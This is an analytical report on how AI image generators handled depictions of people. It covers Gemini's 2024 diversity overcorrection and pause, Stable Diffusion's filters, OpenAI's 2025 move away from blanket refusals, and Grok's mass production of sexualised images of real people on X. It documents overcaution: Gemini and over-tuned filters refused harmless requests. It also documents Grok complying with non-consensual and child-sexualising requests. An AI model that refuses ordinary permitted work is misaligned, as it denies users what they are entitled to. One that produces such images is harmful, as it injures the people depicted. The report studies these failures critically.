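Musk, who owned X and a rival AI company, called Gemini's programming "racist" and "anti-civilizational". House Republicans shared a New York Post cover about the pictures with the caption "Joe Biden's America". Critics at first relied on the screenshots as evidence of deliberate bias against white people, but soon looked for evidence inside the company. In *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, Block and Reingold (2024) interviewed former employees who blamed a culture that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of excellence. One interviewee, Shaun Maguire, a partner at Google's investment arm from 2016 to 2019, considered the pictures a symptom of a broken culture, as The Washington Times (2024) also reported. Fox Business' *Google Gemini backlash exposes comments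 from employees on Trump* collected old videos and comments in which employees discussed politics and race.

Most of this is evidence about what people at Google believed, and Maguire had left more than four years before the launch. It doesn't show that anyone decided to leave white people out of pictures. Solana reports more relevant evidence from people close to the project, who told him that the team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before the launch. If they were right, Google released a product with a known defect. Ideology could explain that, but so could a deadline or a belief that few users would request images of Vikings.

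Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, first accused Google of timidity for altering history to avoid bad press. Within a week, after seeing Gemini's text answers on political topics, he blamed the company's culture instead. He called for the removal of employees who wanted to use Google for a political programme and of the managers who had let them, "up to and including" Pichai.

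Google's executives defended what Gemini's developers had tried to do but regretted how they had done it. Hassabis called the variety "a well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly", in a talk covered by Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024). The executives had an obvious interest in this reading, but some people without that interest shared it. Margaret Mitchell, who had founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team before Google fired her, argued in Time that Gemini's developers had foreseen one problem, too many white people in neutral or flattering scenes, but had not worked through other predictable uses such as historical pictures. She based this on Gemini's output and her own experience, and she called her account of who had influence in the project a guess. Albergotti also saw a technical error in the guardrails around the model. Even a user who had posted images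 of the German soldiers thought it good to portray diversity "in certain cases".

The statistician Nate Silver disagreed, writing in a post quoted by Stratechery that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed" and that prompts such as "Vikings" were the base case, not an edge case. He had a point. Google had deliberately built a system that altered the race of people in pictures, and calling the result a technical error makes it sound more accidental than it was. But Google also implemented the system badly, because it made no exception for historical subjects. The evidence doesn't establish that Google ever intended to exclude white people.

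Haste may help explain why nobody caught the problem. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI who was judging from outside Google, told Platformer that the people doing this work there "probably weren't given resources" to do it properly in the time available. The Associated Press reported that Google's researchers had withheld the first Imagen from the public in 2022, partly because of concerns about bias, and that competition had grown much fiercer since ChatGPT appeared. Pichai's memo is better evidence of haste. He promised improved launch processes and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, less than four weeks after Google had reported red-teaming in its launch post. Testing prompts such as "a Viking" and "a pope" would have quickly exposed the fault.

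Others emphasised who was complaining. Robertson, citing the Daily Dot, wrote that the controversy had been promoted "largely — though not exclusively" by right-wing figures. Popular Science reported that some accounts used the pictures to support an unfounded conspiracy theory that Google was purposely trying to eliminate white people from image results. The critics' politics explain the speed and tone of the outcry better than its cause, because reporters got similar pictures themselves. Robertson also raised an objection from the other political side, that showing women of colour in a nineteenth-century Senate hides the discrimination that kept them out.

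These readings overlap, and a sound aim, poor execution and a hurried launch together explain most of what is known. But the disagreement affects what gets fixed. According to Solana, the Gemini team decided that its real mistake was generating Black and Asian Nazis, which were offensive to people of colour, rather than leaving out white people. A team that believed this would change how Gemini handled historical prompts but not prompts such as "an American woman".

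### What added variety costs in historical accuracy

Google had switched the feature off, so researchers could not use Gemini to measure the problem. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 instead. Its benchmark, DoFaiR, has 756 fact-checked cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case pairs a historical event with a group of participants, and records which races or sexes took part and which was the most common. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o generated the events and groups, a program retrieved Wikipedia passages about them, and GPT-4o labelled each case from those passages. Two people checked 130 cases and found about 93 percent of the labels correct.

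The researchers asked each generator for the faces of representative people in the group. They then repeated the request with each of two diversity phrases from earlier research. Phrase A specified people from diverse racial or gender groups. Phrase B added the condition that anyone could belong to the group regardless of skin colour, race or gender. A classifier sorted the faces into seven racial groups and two sexes.

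One measure of accuracy is the share of groups that a picture correctly shows or leaves out, based on who took part in the event. Suppose everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. Of the seven groups, the picture correctly includes one and correctly omits four, so it scores 5/7, or 71 percent. Another measure compares the number of groups in the picture with the number at the event, and here the picture has two too many. The table gives DALL·E 3's results for race, with the second measure converted from percentages into numbers of groups.

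| Prompt | Accuracy, phrase A | Accuracy, phrase B | Surplus groups, A | Surplus groups, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity phrase | 64.9% | 64.9% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Diversity phrase alone | 56.6% | 56.4% | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Phrase, plus "think step by step" | 64.8% | 62.9% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Phrase, plus facts recalled by a language model | 66.1% | 60.9% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Phrase, plus facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

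The diversity phrases lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy by about eight percentage points. But DALL·E 3 already got about a third of the groups wrong with the plain prompt, so a generator without any diversity intervention is also an unreliable guide to history. Some of those errors may be the classifier's. The phrases increased racial variety in 54.7 percent of cases, and accuracy fell in 63.8 percent of those, so the trade-off was not universal.

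Wan and colleagues report a much more dramatic headline figure, an average increase of 181.66 percent in the divergence from real diversity levels. This is the mean of four percentage increases for DALL·E 3, two for race and two for gender. The race increases, 50 and 63 percent, are safer to rely on than the gender increases, which both exceed 300 percent largely because the starting value was very small. One of the gender increases also rests on a row of results identical to a row for Stable Diffusion, which looks like a copying error.

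The proposed remedy, Fact-Augmented Intervention, has a language model establish who took part before the generator draws the picture. One version relies on what the model learned in training, while the other has it turn passages from Wikipedia into instructions for the picture. The Wikipedia version worked best, and was more accurate than the plain prompt even with the diversity phrase still in place. Asking the model to reason step by step was less reliable, nearly restoring the original accuracy for race but not for gender. The model could correctly note that only men had been present and then follow the diversity phrase by planning to include women.

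The test probably overstates the accuracy of the Wikipedia version, because that version searched for facts in the same way as the program that built the answer key. It still got about three groups in ten wrong. Each test case also names an event that has its own coverage, while Gemini's users had typed prompts like "a US senator from the 1800s", for which a system must first detect that there is something to look up.

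### The staged return

Google announced the return of people on 28 August 2024, six months after Hassabis had hoped to restore them within a few weeks. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, all users would get a new image model, Imagen 3, but only subscribers to the Advanced, Business and Enterprise plans would be able to generate people, in an early version starting in English. In October users without a subscription still couldn't do so, and the cheapest way to get access cost $19.99 a month after a free trial, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024). Li's *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reported that the feature had begun to reach some free accounts, apparently in early 2025. Many users had therefore been unable to make even ordinary pictures of people for about a year because of other people's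 prompts.

When it returned, Gemini would not generate photorealistic, identifiable individuals, minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Little of this was new. The February launch post had mentioned filters for named people and for violent and explicit images. It had not mentioned minors, though Solana's sources described a check for children in the original system. Taken literally, the rule on minors would exclude pupils from Raghavan's example of a Black teacher in a classroom. None of the announced rules concerned race or history, the subjects of the complaint, so any changes Google made there were in the controls and the model.

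Google's announcement described the repair as "technical improvements", better evaluation sets, red-teaming and "clear product principles". According to the model's technical report, *Imagen 3* (2024), red-teamers looked for historical inaccuracies, and evaluators checked for mismatches when a prompt named a historically or culturally defined group. The evaluators found that the model "matched user expected behavior", but the report doesn't give the number of prompts or failures.

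The technical report has figures for the defaults. Across 140 professions, with 100 pictures of each, the share of people in the three lightest skin tones fell from 71 percent with Imagen 2 to 59 percent with Imagen 3, and the share who looked like women rose from 30 to 36 percent. In a separate test with general prompts for people, the share of prompts that produced only one sex fell from 50 to 15 percent. The image model had become more varied on its own, so Google could have relied less on rewriting prompts. It is unknown whether it did, because Google's explanation, the memo, the announcement and the technical report contain nothing about prompt rewriting in Gemini. Google also did not disclose the original diversity instruction, which harmless prompts the system had refused, how the company corrected the refusals, or the results of the "extensive testing" that Raghavan had promised.

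Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) independently tested Imagen 3 in *Beyond Overcorrection*, using 60 prompts and making 100 pictures for each. Twenty prompts, such as "farmer", left both sex and race open, 20 fixed the sex, as "pope" does, and 20 fixed the race, as "samurai" does. They measured precision, the share of the groups shown that fit the prompt, and recall, the share of the groups fitting the prompt that were shown. Imagen 3 had high precision and low recall. It rarely added people who didn't fit, but it showed too narrow a range of people for open prompts, which was also the complaint about DALL·E 2 in 2022. The test covered the image model, so Gemini may have behaved differently.

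Adobe's Firefly had the highest recall of the nine models as released, but it also misplaced people more often than the others. Friedrich and colleagues added a step to Stable Diffusion 3.5 in which a language model identified which traits a prompt left open, and the system rewrote the prompt accordingly. This version beat both Firefly and the unmodified Stable Diffusion on precision and recall. In this small test of sixty prompts, a generator could vary how it depicted farmers without changing how it depicted popes.

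## From broad refusals to narrower rules

Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people when it could not get the model to depict them correctly. Several early content policies were just as broad, blocking whole subjects because some images of them could do harm. Companies have since replaced some of these bans with narrower rules. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, made an early change of this kind in December 2022, when it relaxed a filter about two weeks after introducing it.

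### How Stable Diffusion 2.0 lost its people

Anyone can download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computer, where Stability AI can't check the prompts or the pictures. The training data is therefore one of the few places where the company can enforce a rule. For version 2.0, released in late November 2022, it removed nude and pornographic images from that data, The Verge (2022) reported. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users on Discord that Stability AI had to choose between blocking images of children and blocking pornographic ones, according to Fortune (2022). He presumably reasoned that a model able to draw both could combine them, and that nobody could prevent this on a user's own machine.

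The filter removed much more than this purpose required. It relied on a detector from LAION, the organisation that had compiled the training images, which scores how likely each picture is to be unsafe. The model documentation hosted by Microsoft gives the cutoff as 0.1 and describes it as conservative. If the score is read as a probability, the filter would discard a picture that was 85 percent likely to be harmless. Stability AI later admitted that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. OpenAI had made a similar mistake with DALL·E 2, whose filters against sexual images removed many harmless pictures of women.

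Users complained on Reddit that Stability AI had "nerfed", or weakened, Stable Diffusion, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022). Others called the change censorship, and one asked on Discord, "What happened to being a snapshot of the internet?", according to Artnet News. Many were also upset that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt no longer imitated the popular fantasy illustrator's work. They suspected that Stability AI had removed artists' work from the training data. Mostaque denied this and blamed a new text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the image model, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*. He did not answer when The Verge asked whether the company had made the changes to reduce its legal risk.

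Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December. "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters," the company wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). The new filter still removed adult content but discarded fewer harmless pictures by mistake, and the company trained version 2.0 further on the enlarged collection. Users could make portraits again, but the official release still did not produce nudes. Anyone could add the missing material by training the model further, so the original filter only delayed determined users. One user quoted by Creative Bloq told the others not to "freak out", since they would soon be able to generate naked celebrities.

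### Why companies start with a ban

OpenAI ran its generators on its own computers, so it had more ways to enforce its rules, but it also began with bans. It used technical measures intended to stop the DALL·E models from depicting any public figure. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, later wrote that broad restrictions "always feel safest (and easiest!)".

Broad refusals are easier than narrower rules because they require little judgment. A company can block politicians with a list of names and a program that looks for them. If it wants to allow satire of politicians but block deception, it has to define both and build a system that can tell a cartoon from a fake news photograph. That system will also make mistakes that the company has to defend one by one, whereas under a ban everyone gets the same answer.

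The drawbacks of a ban are also hard to see. A history teacher who can't get a picture of a Nazi rally will probably reword the request or give up, and the refusal leaves no picture to circulate. If the generator produces a piece of Nazi propaganda, newspapers can publish it the next day and name the company. Refusals sometimes become news, as Gemini's did, but usually only when they look absurd or seem to single out a group.

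OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October edition of the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists three goals: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm". The last goal gives OpenAI good reason to worry more about producing one scandalous picture than about disappointing many teachers.

### What OpenAI changed in March 2025

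On 25 March 2025 OpenAI introduced the image generator built into GPT-4o and relaxed several of its rules. Jang (2025), in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, described this as a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. OpenAI published the details with the launch, in an addendum to the GPT-4o system card.

| Subject | Before | From March 2025 |
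|---|---|---|
| Adult public figures | Blocked | Allowed unless the person opts out |
| Hateful symbols | Blocked | Allowed in a critical, educational or neutral context |
| Requests to change racial features or body weight | Refused | Allowed |
| Children | Bans on sexual content | Stronger bans on sexual content, and no edits to uploaded photographs of children |

ChatGPT could now draw adult public figures from a name alone. OpenAI applied the same limits as for uploaded photographs of people, so it still tried to block sexual, hateful and some violent pictures of public figures, and photorealistic pictures of those under 18. It said the change would allow educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

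Anyone who objected could ask to be put on an opt-out list. Jang wrote that the list was open to "anyone who can be depicted by our models", but the addendum offered it to public figures, and a reader of her post asked what "normal" people were supposed to do. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) separately prohibits editing a picture of a real person without that person's explicit consent. Under these two rules, a user needed a senator's consent to alter a photograph of her, but could type her name and get a new photorealistic picture unless she had already opted out.

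The new rule allowed hateful symbols such as swastikas as long as the picture did not clearly praise or endorse an extremist agenda. Jang argued that a complete ban could prevent real educational and cultural uses, and said OpenAI was still working on ways to recognise misuse. The company also generally allowed violence in artistic or fictional scenes, but tried to prevent photorealistic gore in certain contexts.

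A rule based on context can only use the information available when the system applies it. The prompt may mention a museum display, but the user can crop the picture and post it anywhere. A filter can check whether the picture itself glorifies Nazism, but it can't check how someone will use a neutral picture of a swastika, and a harasser may need only the symbol to frighten a particular person.

**Racial features and body weight.** Jang gave two examples of requests that the model used to refuse, "make this person's eyes look more Asian" and "make this person heavier". She attributed the refusals to a lack of clear guidelines, so OpenAI seems to have corrected the model's behaviour rather than repealed a rule. A user may make such requests to design a character or to see himself as he looked ten years ago, but they can also be used to mock someone. The addendum acknowledges that people may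 find ways to bully others that only the victim would recognise. For those cases, OpenAI relied on people reporting the abuse afterwards.

OpenAI deliberately chose caution with images of children. ChatGPT could produce a new photorealistic picture of a child, subject to its other safety rules, but it would not edit an uploaded photograph of one. OpenAI enforced this with a classifier that sorted uploads into photorealistic child, photorealistic adult, or neither. The classifier labelled any picture with both an adult and a child as "child", which ruled out editing most family photographs. OpenAI also tuned it to label doubtful cases "child".

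In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97 percent of the 1,113 photographs of children. But about 270 of the images it labelled as children, or 20 percent, did not show children. It also failed to recognise about 22 percent of the adults as adults. A young-looking woman who wanted to change the background of her own portrait could therefore be refused under a rule intended to protect children. Most people would accept such refusals to prevent sexual images of children. OpenAI said it would consider whether it could safely allow such edits in the future.

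OpenAI also broadly refused requests for images in the style of a living artist, calling this a "conservative approach" while it learned how artists used the tool. The rule as written covered individual artists but not studios, and the launch became famous for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, as TechCrunch's *OpenAI peels back ChatGPT’s safeguards around image creation* describes.

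### Jang's case for fewer refusals

Jang made a better argument than the usual appeal to creative freedom because she considered the consequences of refusing. Her strongest example is Asian eyes. Refusing to draw a feature that more than a billion people have implies that there is something offensive about it. Gemini's refusals to draw white people had a similar effect a year earlier, whatever their cause. This doesn't mean companies should allow every such request, but they can't assume that refusing is neutral.

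Second, she argued that companies undercount everyday benefits. She recalled colleagues asking whether people really needed better memes when the same memes could hurt someone, and objected to having to justify small pleasures against hypothetical disasters. She also mentioned the harm caused by inaction, which some people call "invisible graveyards", though she found the phrase too morbid for this context.

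This is right but incomplete. At OpenAI's volume, small benefits add up, but so do rare harms, and Jang did not estimate either. The benefits and harms also fall on different people. When a user makes a funny picture of a colleague, the colleague bears any harm it does. Jang's comments about trusting users' creativity were mainly about the people who type prompts. BGR, a technology news site, objected to how easily the new rules would let ChatGPT make deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or recordings of real people. Labels and safeguards can reduce that harm, but the person depicted did not choose to take the risk.

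Jang's third argument was that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. A year later, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* repeated the idea, warning that a company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models obeyed only instructions they considered good for society.

Narrower rules usually require more judgment calls. When OpenAI blocked every swastika, no employee had to decide whether a particular use was educational. Under the new rule, employees have to define clear praise for extremism and train a model to apply that definition millions of times. They also decided to ban nearly all edits to photos of children, to protect living artists, and to protect politicians only if they ask. These decisions may all be correct, but employees of an AI company are still deciding what other people may create, though they now rely more on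 judgments of harm and less on taste.

The opt-out list is the only measure that hands a decision to public figures themselves, but only those who know about it can use it. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) observed in April, as pictures of public figures spread, that Australian politicians had apparently either decided against opting out or did not know that they could. Willison, in *Introducing 4o image generation*, had wondered whether there would be "a stampede of public figures" to the form. OpenAI has not said how many people have used it. Low use alone would not show whether the policy respects public figures' wishes, because it could mean either that most of them don't mind or that most have never heard of the form.

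An opt-out also requires the person depicted to opt out separately with every company that uses such a system. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* notes that creative industries raised this objection to opt-outs for AI training data. OpenAI itself had criticised opt-out proposals, citing problems with implementation.

An opt-in rule for every public figure, though, would give the most powerful people a veto over satire. If newspapers needed politicians' advance consent to print cartoons of them, they would print very few. An opt-out gives public figures the same veto, only later. A rule that judged the picture regardless of whether its subject approved would protect political speech better than either, but it would work only if filters could tell satire from deception.

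### Complaints, competition or better filters

OpenAI loosened its general principles before its image rules. In February 2025 it issued a new Model Spec that embraced "intellectual freedom", which OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes as the idea that people should be able to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". A Verge article republished by TechYes reported that users and developers had been asking for a "grown-up mode", and Jang said the company had incorporated much of the feedback on its first Spec. TechCrunch treated the image changes as part of the same plan to make ChatGPT refuse less. Complaints about refusals therefore had some influence, although those on record were mostly about ChatGPT in general rather than images specifically.

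Jang also credited "more precise technical levers". The 2025 safety stack already used a safety reasoning model to check finished pictures, and rules that depend on context require that kind of tool. Better filters are a good explanation for the change on hateful symbols. They explain less about the changes on eyes and body weight, where, by Jang's account, OpenAI had lacked a guideline. They also made it easier to block a sexual picture of a politician while allowing an ordinary one, but they can't explain why OpenAI let public figures opt out instead of asking them to opt in.

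Competition is the most likely additional reason for that choice, but also the hardest to prove. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* pointed out that rivals such as Elon Musk's company xAI restricted images less, which may have pressured OpenAI to keep up. A user who couldn't get a picture of Donald Trump from ChatGPT could get one from xAI's Grok. With an opt-out, OpenAI could offer nearly every famous face on the first day, instead of the almost none it would have had with an opt-in. But Jang did not mention competitors, and the only evidence for their influence is that the timing and the incentive fit.

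Criticism of a rival, Gemini, also had some effect. The addendum reports a test of whether the generator changed the known race or sex of historical figures in prompts such as "The founding fathers". Willison thought Gemini's failure inspired this test. OpenAI could thus relax its rules after a year in which the most ridiculed image generator was one that people saw as too controlling.

Complaints probably changed what OpenAI wanted to do, and better filters made parts of it possible. How much either mattered relative to competition is unknown, partly because the addendum gives an over-refusal rate for the new system but not for DALL·E 3 on the same prompts. Without that comparison, outsiders can't tell how much stricter the old filters were or how much the new ones had improved.

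### What OpenAI tightened afterwards

The opt-out caused problems within months, when OpenAI applied it to video. In autumn 2025 the company launched Sora 2, an app that makes realistic videos with sound, and allowed celebrities to opt out of having their likeness used. This "backfired", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes*. Users made fake footage of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and many other dead people, who could not opt out, according to an NPR report published by Michigan Public (2025). Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that rights holders would be able to opt in instead. OpenAI added further restrictions after complaints from Hollywood studios, unions and talent agencies, Michigan Public also reported.

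OpenAI's stated rule for Sora is now close to the reverse of its 2025 image policy. According to *Creating with Sora safely*, the company takes measures to block public figures unless they have created a "character", a stored version of their face and voice that they can allow others to use and later withdraw. Video with a cloned voice can deceive people more easily than a still picture, which gives OpenAI a reason to treat the two differently. But the people who complained about Sora were also organised in a way that the politicians in the 2025 pictures were not. They had unions, agents and lawyers, and their complaints threatened OpenAI's relations with an entire industry.

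OpenAI has become more explicit about fakes of real people in still images. The system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and Images 2.5 (September 2026) both warn that greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes, including political and sexual ones, and state that such images violate its usage policies. Neither card mentions the opt-out list. The September card also lists religious figures, religious satire and "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among the subjects the system should guard against. The 2025 addendum had no category for religion and named satire as one of the benefits of the looser rules. OpenAI has not explained why it now lists religious satire as a risk, or said how much of it the system blocks.

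The September results suggest that the narrower approach is still in use for other subjects. The figures below come from OpenAI's test of the Sunburst version of Images 2.5 with hostile prompts.

| Subject of the hostile prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
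| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |

The system still blocks nearly all sexual requests, much as a broad ban would. For hate, extremism and politics, it usually returns a picture that the grader considers acceptable. The prompts are hostile, so the table doesn't show how the system treats a teacher's request for a swastika in a museum. Some samples also appear to be small. The extremism percentages are consistent with a set of 39 prompts, in which case the improvement from 2.56 percent for Images 2.0 to zero is a difference of one picture.

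Both 2026 cards also describe a shift in how OpenAI judges its filters, from matching outputs against a list of forbidden categories to assessing the risk of real harm, a change Jang had argued for. The new policy depends on avoiding needless refusals, but unlike the 2025 addendum, neither card includes an over-refusal rate to show whether OpenAI does so.

The latest version of the Model Spec, from 29 October 2026, applies to OpenAI's models in general, but its principles are relevant to images. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as organised around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that harm minimisation includes respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care includes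 attention to the people affected. Under a new passage, models should use the context of a conversation to work out what someone wants.

If a user uploads a photograph of a friend and asks for a heavier version, faithfulness to intent favours making the edit, as OpenAI decided in 2025. Attention to the people affected means also considering the friend's interests, which Jang's post hardly discussed. Context might settle the matter, for instance if the user has explained that the friend wants to see a costume design, or if the user has spent ten minutes insulting him. The values identify what a model should consider, but not how much evidence of malice should be enough for a refusal.

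*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them "philosophically and practically similar", with the absolute prohibitions unchanged. Its main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. This criticism applies to most disputes about images, which are difficult cases.

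## Images of real people without their consent

OpenAI loosened its rules on pictures of real people in 2025 because it thought it had been refusing too much. But companies released other products with few limits on such pictures, then added limits after the people depicted, or others acting for them, complained.

In an early case, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X in January 2024. One post reached more than 45 million views before the platform removed it. The news site 404 Media traced some of the images to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft Designer, a free tool that ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Microsoft's code of conduct already prohibited sexual images made without consent, so the company strengthened Designer's filters within days instead of adding a new rule.

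### What Grok allowed on X

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has been part of X since December 2024. Anyone on X can mention Grok in a public thread, and it replies there. In December 2025 all users became able to generate and edit images with it, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), which covers a lawsuit that Virginia later filed. A user could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to change her clothes, and the altered picture would appear publicly under the original.

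Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain why building Grok into X made abuse much easier. Previously, someone who wanted a fake sexual image of a real person had to find a tool that would make one, obtain a photograph, generate the picture in private and publish it elsewhere. On X, the tool was part of the site, the photograph was often already there, and Grok's reply was itself a public post. Any check on the finished picture in a public thread was therefore also the last step before publication, whereas in ChatGPT that check determines whether one user sees the picture.

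xAI's written rules were stricter than its product. Grok posted pictures of minors in minimal clothing although its acceptable use policy prohibited sexualising children, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Virginia alleges that xAI's published instructions for the model included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage.

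Assuming good intent reduces over-refusals, but the assumption covers only the user's motives. If a user asks a model to edit a photograph so that a colleague appears undressed, the request doesn't show whether the colleague consents.

xAI also seems to have had few people working on the problem. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents, reported by The Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. By one estimate Grok had 83.5 million monthly users at the end of that year.

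### Counting the pictures

On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. From then to 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

The newspaper and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and campaign group, each estimated how many of these images were sexual. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports a count by Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports another by AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris.

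| Estimate by | Images covered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised pictures of women, men or children | 65%, or 3.0 million |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressing pictures | 85%, or 6,700 an hour |
| AI Forensics | A sample of more than 20,000 | People in "minimal attire" | More than half |

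The New York Times ran two AI models on 525,000 images that Grok had posted in the first week of January. One model identified images of women and the other judged whether they were sexual, and people then checked a selection by hand. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images, classified 12,995 of them as sexualised with the help of AI, and applied that share to a total of 4.6 million.

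Sampling error explains almost none of the gap between 1.8 and 3.0 million, because a random sample of 20,000 should give the share to within one percentage point. The two groups counted different things. CCDH included men and children, covered two more days, and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. The newspaper's estimate was deliberately conservative.

CCDH also did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. If a woman asked Grok to show her in a new swimsuit, the image would count. The 3 million is therefore an estimate of all sexualised images, with or without consent, and the number made without consent must be lower by an unknown amount.

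The figure for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. With so few cases, chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and even the low end would mean about 1,700 such images a day on a public website. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the finding because 23,000 is the middle of the range and the category included children in swimwear.

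Over 24 hours, Oh counted 6,700 undressing images an hour from Grok. The five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 new ones an hour in the same period.

### The limits of 9 and 14 January

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. On 9 January Grok announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images, so most users lost the feature. (The New York Times dates the change to 8 January.) Those who kept it had given X their payment details, which in theory made them easier to identify if they misused it.

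The British government called the change "insulting" to victims because it made creating unlawful images a premium service. Henry Ajder, an expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that people can easily give false details, and that identifying offenders afterwards doesn't limit what the model will draw. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, had more direct evidence against the change. Users had turned photographs from her X profile into explicit images, some of which, she said, showed her as a minor. Many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, which suggests that their users were paying.

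Conger and colleagues report that the payment limit considerably reduced the number of images. But according to TechSpot, the limit at first covered only public requests to Grok, and free users could still edit images elsewhere in X's and xAI's products.

On 14 January X announced two further measures. It blocked all users, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit images of real people into revealing clothing "such as bikinis". It also blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only in places where such images are illegal. Under X's wording, a subscriber in a country without such a law could no longer have Grok edit a photograph of a real woman in this way, but might still be able to have it generate a new image of her in a bikini.

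Both measures applied only to Grok on X. The New York Times reported on 22 January that users could still generate sexual content in private on Grok's separate app and website. The newspaper also found that Grok's account on X now largely ignored requests for bikinis, which X had named in its announcement, but fulfilled some closely related requests. TechSpot reported that The Verge still obtained sexualised edits of real women in Britain after the announcement, even though the geographic block applied there.

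Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok more systematically. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that it sometimes produced sexualised images even when they told it that the person depicted did not consent. The Irish Examiner's version of the story, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, notes that Grok's public account was no longer producing the same flood of images. ChatGPT and Meta's assistant declined similar requests, according to Devdiscourse's *Controversy Over Elon Musk's Grok* (2026). Filters normally lack information about consent, but the reporters had supplied it, so the difficulty of detecting consent can't explain Grok's failures.

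To measure what remained on X, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them. A model that processes both images and text flagged 2,643 as cases where a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok supplied it. After adding human annotation, the researchers put the number at about 1,500, or 3 percent of the conversations they could analyse. They could not retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or X had deleted them, so the true share may be higher.

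Among the abusive conversations, 60 percent included a request to make the person's appearance more revealing, and 54 percent included a request to put them in a sexualised outfit. Five weeks before the study began, X had announced that technology now prevented such edits.

This 3 percent is not directly comparable with CCDH's 65 percent, because CCDH counted every sexualised picture, whoever had asked for it, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests aimed at real people. Abuse almost certainly fell sharply, given the Reuters finding, but the size of the fall can't be calculated from these two studies. The abuse also continued throughout the five weeks of the second study, so it was not just a brief continuation of what happened in January.

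### Where the cases stood in December 2026

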